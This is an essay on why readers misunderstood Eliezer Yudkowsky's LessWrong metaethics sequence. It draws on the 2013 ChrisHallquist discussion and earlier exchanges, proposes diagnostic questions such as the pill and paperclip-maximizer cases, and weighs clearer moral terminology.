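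Other people in the discussion really were puzzled. One couldn't see how rightness could be "baked into" a subject matter, and described feeling close to understanding, then a little dizzy, then deciding they didn't understand after all. Another told Yudkowsky that his difference with relativists was largely one of definition, because they use "morality" for whatever system of values moves an agent on reflection, while he uses it only for the system that moves humans.

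Yudkowsky and Komponisto also disagreed about whether ordinary people think of moral facts as something every agent has to obey. Yudkowsky thought ordinary people just believe it is wrong to sneak into Jane's tent and steal her water gourd, and that nobody talks about transcendent moral stuff until they have done bad philosophy for a long time. This is a question about what people believe, so rereading the essays won't answer it, and neither man offered any evidence.

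By 2011 Yudkowsky accepted that his explanation hadn't worked for everyone. Muehlhauser still couldn't work out what the theory was, and Yudkowsky replied that he wasn't sure what to do about "the partial failure of the metaethics sequence". He thought he had already resolved the confusions Muehlhauser was setting out to resolve, but that "only some people got the writeup". He offered to talk it over by video or in person.

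Muehlhauser had a good way of finding his mistakes. In another exchange that year, he numbered the points he thought he understood and asked Yudkowsky to check them. Yudkowsky accepted the first four and questioned the fifth, that nothing is fundamentally moral. Yudkowsky asked what it would be like if something were, and said that if Muehlhauser couldn't answer, the phrase was confused, not simply false. He also suspected that Muehlhauser was heading towards a theory that things become valuable when somebody values them. Yudkowsky rejected that theory because he didn't think it mattered morally whether a paperclip maximizer likes paperclips.

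Komponisto thought Yudkowsky had misjudged his better critics. They could distinguish the meaning of a word from the reason it has that meaning, and they still didn't find the theory objective enough. Chappell is the clearest example, because he rejected the theory even though his summary of it helped other readers understand it.

### What readers blamed in 2013

On 29 October 2013, ChrisHallquist asked on LessWrong why people hadn't understood the essays, and the discussion ran to 231 comments. More than thirty of them belong to one argument, almost entirely between two users, about whether there are objective moral facts rather than about the essays. Readers there vote comments up or down, and the leading answers scored 38 (Ishaan), 26 (Muehlhauser), 17 each (gjm and nshepperd), 15 (Bensinger) and 12 (Jack).

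Ishaan called the problem "an entirely semantic confusion". He thought Yudkowsky uses "good" for one particular standard, roughly what humanity would want on reflection, so Pebblesorters don't care about good. Yudkowsky's confused readers, he thought, use "good" for whatever an agent thinks everyone ought to do, so Pebblesorters think prime heaps are good. Ishaan thought Yudkowsky and these readers had nearly the same picture of the world and described it in different languages. He compared their dispute to asking whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, which depends only on how we define "sound".

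According to nshepperd, the readers who took Yudkowsky for a relativist had confused sense with reference. Suppose humans value only cake. If we define "good" as "whatever humans value", cake stops being good when humans stop valuing it, but if we define "good" as cake, cake stays good whatever humans value. Both definitions pick out cake today, so they are easy to confuse. nshepperd thought Yudkowsky's definition was like the second.

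In one comment, gjm wrote that Yudkowsky defines good and bad by what human beings value, then says that death and misery are objectively bad. gjm added that this sounds to many people like "moral relativism plus terminological games". After reading nshepperd's reply, gjm called the comment "downright misleading", blamed the temptation to be brief when typing on a tablet, and endorsed nshepperd's description instead. The retracted comment and its correction have the same score.

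Muehlhauser didn't think he had confused two meanings. He said he was still confused, but he could identify exactly what he thought was missing, an argument that human values would converge. Without one, the essays had asserted but not shown that realism is true and not just possible. When Hallquist referred him to Yudkowsky's essay on the psychological unity of humankind, Muehlhauser called it more of a hand-wave than an argument. He replied by listing nine works pessimistic about convergence, which he admitted was also a hand-wave, and said he knew of only one optimistic philosophical work. Ishaan objected that some of the nine are about rational agents in general, not humans.

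The user buybuydandavis complained that Yudkowsky had written about an abstract computation without making clear whether it captured one person's values, another's or some mixture, so readers supplied their own answers. The user guessed that Yudkowsky was being vague on purpose, because he could easily have cleared the matter up. There is no evidence for that guess, but the complaint is sound, since some of Yudkowsky's statements suggest that all humans share one function and others suggest that they don't.

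These explanations are compatible, because they apply to different readers. Gjm's first comment contains the mistake nshepperd described, but Jack didn't make it. He called nshepperd's account "an excellent description of the argument" and then asked why we need the word "good" as a middleman, when everyone who wants to know what is good has to look at human values anyway. Nshepperd answered that people who value cake need a word for cake, especially when planning to get some. Jack would accept this if everybody understood that goodness, like cake, is something we made rather than discovered, but he thought most of the world believes otherwise.

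Ishaan's explanation fits many readers, but real disagreement may remain after we separate the two meanings. Hare imagined a missionary among cannibals who use their word for "good" to praise people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. The missionary uses "good" to praise other qualities. In *Disagreement and the Semantics*, Plunkett and Sundell (2013) note that most people think the missionary and the cannibals disagree, and that philosophers have often inferred that both must mean the same thing by "good". Plunkett and Sundell argue instead that people can mean different things by a word and still disagree, for instance about how everyone ought to use it.

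Two doctors who argue about whether alcoholism is a disease may agree on all the medical facts and still have something to argue about, because the word affects who gets treatment and who gets blamed. People also treat an act differently when they call it wrong, so it matters which standard the word refers to. The question of whether a falling tree makes a sound is a poor comparison because almost nothing depends on what we call a sound.

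### Why the votes don't settle it

Readers liked Ishaan's answer, which scored 38, but their approval doesn't show that it was accurate. It explains well why a paperclip maximizer doesn't have false beliefs about goodness. But it leaves out the rigidity that Tyrrell McAllister thought the theory needed, so a newcomer who relied on it could still think that goodness would change if our considered wishes did.

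Somebody also asked readers in a poll whether they had understood the essays on first reading. Enough said yes to surprise Hallquist, who began to wonder whether the complaints had come from a loud minority. Another participant pointed out that many people who misunderstand something don't know it. That can explain some of the yes answers, but not why other readers reported being confused.

The people in the discussion had all chosen to answer a question about misunderstanding, and most were interested enough in Yudkowsky to have read at least some of his essays, so readers who gave up early were probably missing. Critics from outside the site aren't a random sample either. In *LessWrong on morality and logic* (2013), the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci commented on two LessWrong pieces about morality that a friend had recommended. He said at the start that he wasn't particularly sympathetic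 to the site and considered some of its ideas "borderline pseudoscience".

Training in philosophy doesn't clearly predict who understood the theory. Hallquist credited his understanding to his philosophical background and to having first read Yudkowsky's story about the Babyeaters. A user called Larks, who had studied philosophy, found the theory much clearer after recognising it as a claim about rigid designation, but thought Yudkowsky used that term incorrectly. Another user, who had never heard of rigid designators, said the essays made perfect sense.

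The discussions show that some readers misread the theory and that others understood it and objected, but not how many there were of each. The user Shmi raised a better question than the one in the poll: "How do you know if you understood it?" Shmi's suggestion, a set of problems to test understanding, got 21 votes.

### Questions to ask a reader

Four questions are enough for a rough test. The first three are about what Yudkowsky thinks, so people who understand him should give the same answers whether or not they agree with him. The last is about what the reader thinks of the theory.

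| Question | Has misread him | Understands and agrees | Understands and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| On his view, would murder be right if a pill made everyone approve of it? | Yes, because "right" means what humans value | No | No |
| On his view, what does a paperclip maximizer believe about killing? | That killing is right, or at least right for it | If it works the matter out, that killing is wrong, but it doesn't care | The same |
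| Does his claim about arguments cover arithmetic? | No, only morality | Yes, and arithmetic is still true | Yes, though morality may differ from arithmetic in other ways |
| What is missing from the theory? | Something he already says, such as that people can be wrong about morality | Nothing essential | For example, a reason a Pebblesorter would have to accept, or evidence that human values converge |

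Nshepperd suggested another way to ask the first question. If somebody told you to sort pebbles into prime heaps, you would start by working out some prime numbers, but if they told you to do whatever Pebblesorters care about, you would start by finding a Pebblesorter and asking. A reader who thinks Yudkowsky's "do what is right" resembles the second instruction has misread him. A critic such as Komponisto will agree that it resembles the first, and add that we would still have to study humans to find out which function to calculate.

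A reader can misunderstand the pill question by imagining the wrong situation. In ChrisHallquist's discussion, the user byrnema, who still wished there were universally compelling arguments, found it easy to imagine that killing babies was right. The babies might be certain to suffer, or they might be baby mosquitoes carrying malaria. But these examples change the babies, whereas the pill changes only the people judging. Byrnema also said that, more generally, their morality seemed to change with the situation they imagined. Someone like this may understand the question and sincerely think that the pill would make murder right, so the question has to begin "on his view". It is worth asking afterwards for the reader's own answer, as evidence about whether the theory is true.

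A reader who gets one of the first three questions wrong may still have a real objection. The best check is to correct the mistake and ask again. Gjm accepted the correction and withdrew the comment. Jack already had the right account in front of him and kept objecting, so he was disagreeing with the theory.

### Choosing clearer words

Komponisto labelled each moral word with the group it belongs to, as in "morality[humans]", to separate the claim about humans from the general claim about every group. But the label doesn't show what happens if humans change. Komponisto added quotation marks around "humans" inside the brackets to express that, and another user had to ask what the quotation marks meant.

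A label can also make a standard seem correct because of who holds it, which is why Yudkowsky refused to write "h-right". In 2011 Muehlhauser asked him whether anything except Gary's preferences could justify a claim about what Gary should do, where the "should" was labeled with Gary's name. Yudkowsky thought the question was badly formed, because when Gary wonders what is right, he is asking something like what would help people have more fun, not what would match the preferences in his own brain. A label that names the function, such as "right by F", avoids this problem, but only readers who already know what F is will understand it.

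Ishaan preferred two separate words, one for the human standard and another for whatever an agent thinks everyone should do. The second word would let us describe aliens by their own standards. For example, Ishaan distinguished a selfish Pebblesorter, who hoards pebbles to build more heaps personally, from an evil one, who knowingly builds heaps that aren't prime. We can't easily make that distinction if we can say only that Pebblesorters don't care about good. But it's hard to decide which meaning keeps the word "good", because each side will think the other has taken it. If we use a single word for the human standard, we also assume that humans share a single standard, which is part of what Muehlhauser doubted.

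Jack wanted everybody to use the standard academic terms, which he thought people could learn from a couple of encyclopedia articles. These terms connect Yudkowsky's theory to a large literature and to objections that philosophers have already considered. The user Douglas_Knight replied that the terms would confuse ordinary readers for the sake of philosophers, who wouldn't understand either because they don't use the words consistently. "Realist" is certainly used inconsistently. Yudkowsky told Roko that he preferred "cognitivist" because people hear "realist" as a claim about transcendent stuff that compels every agent.

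"Cognitivist" is less ambiguous but gives a reader very little information, since error theorists and simple subjectivists are cognitivists too. Readers can also misunderstand it, as Douglas_Knight did by first treating it as a label for anti-realists, then correcting this after gjm pointed out that realists are also cognitivists.

People can keep some of the precision of the academic terms by stating the claims behind them separately. *Questions for Moral Realists*, another LessWrong post, divides moral realism into three claims. It accepts one, that moral statements succeed in referring to something real, and rejects another, that there is only one true moral standard. Stating both positions tells readers more than saying only "I am a realist" or "I am not".

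TheOtherDave, another user, suggested that people stop saying "good" if others are likely to misunderstand it. We could say only that we value what we currently value. This would prevent anyone from using a moral word to give a mere preference more authority. TheOtherDave understood why people would resist, since saying that an AI does good sounds much better than saying it "merely" does what we currently value.

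But this wording loses the distinction that Yudkowsky cared about most. If everyone took the pill, "we value murder" would become true, and a person who had given up moral words would have no short way to say that murder was still wrong. They could say that the victims would still die and lose everything they cared about, which is close to how Yudkowsky would answer. But nobody can list everything that matters this way, so we need a moral word to cover the rest.

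For someone new to the theory, the examples of the pill and the paperclip maximizer work better than any of these terms. A newcomer can understand what Yudkowsky thinks about each example without having heard of cognitivism, and can then say what they reject.
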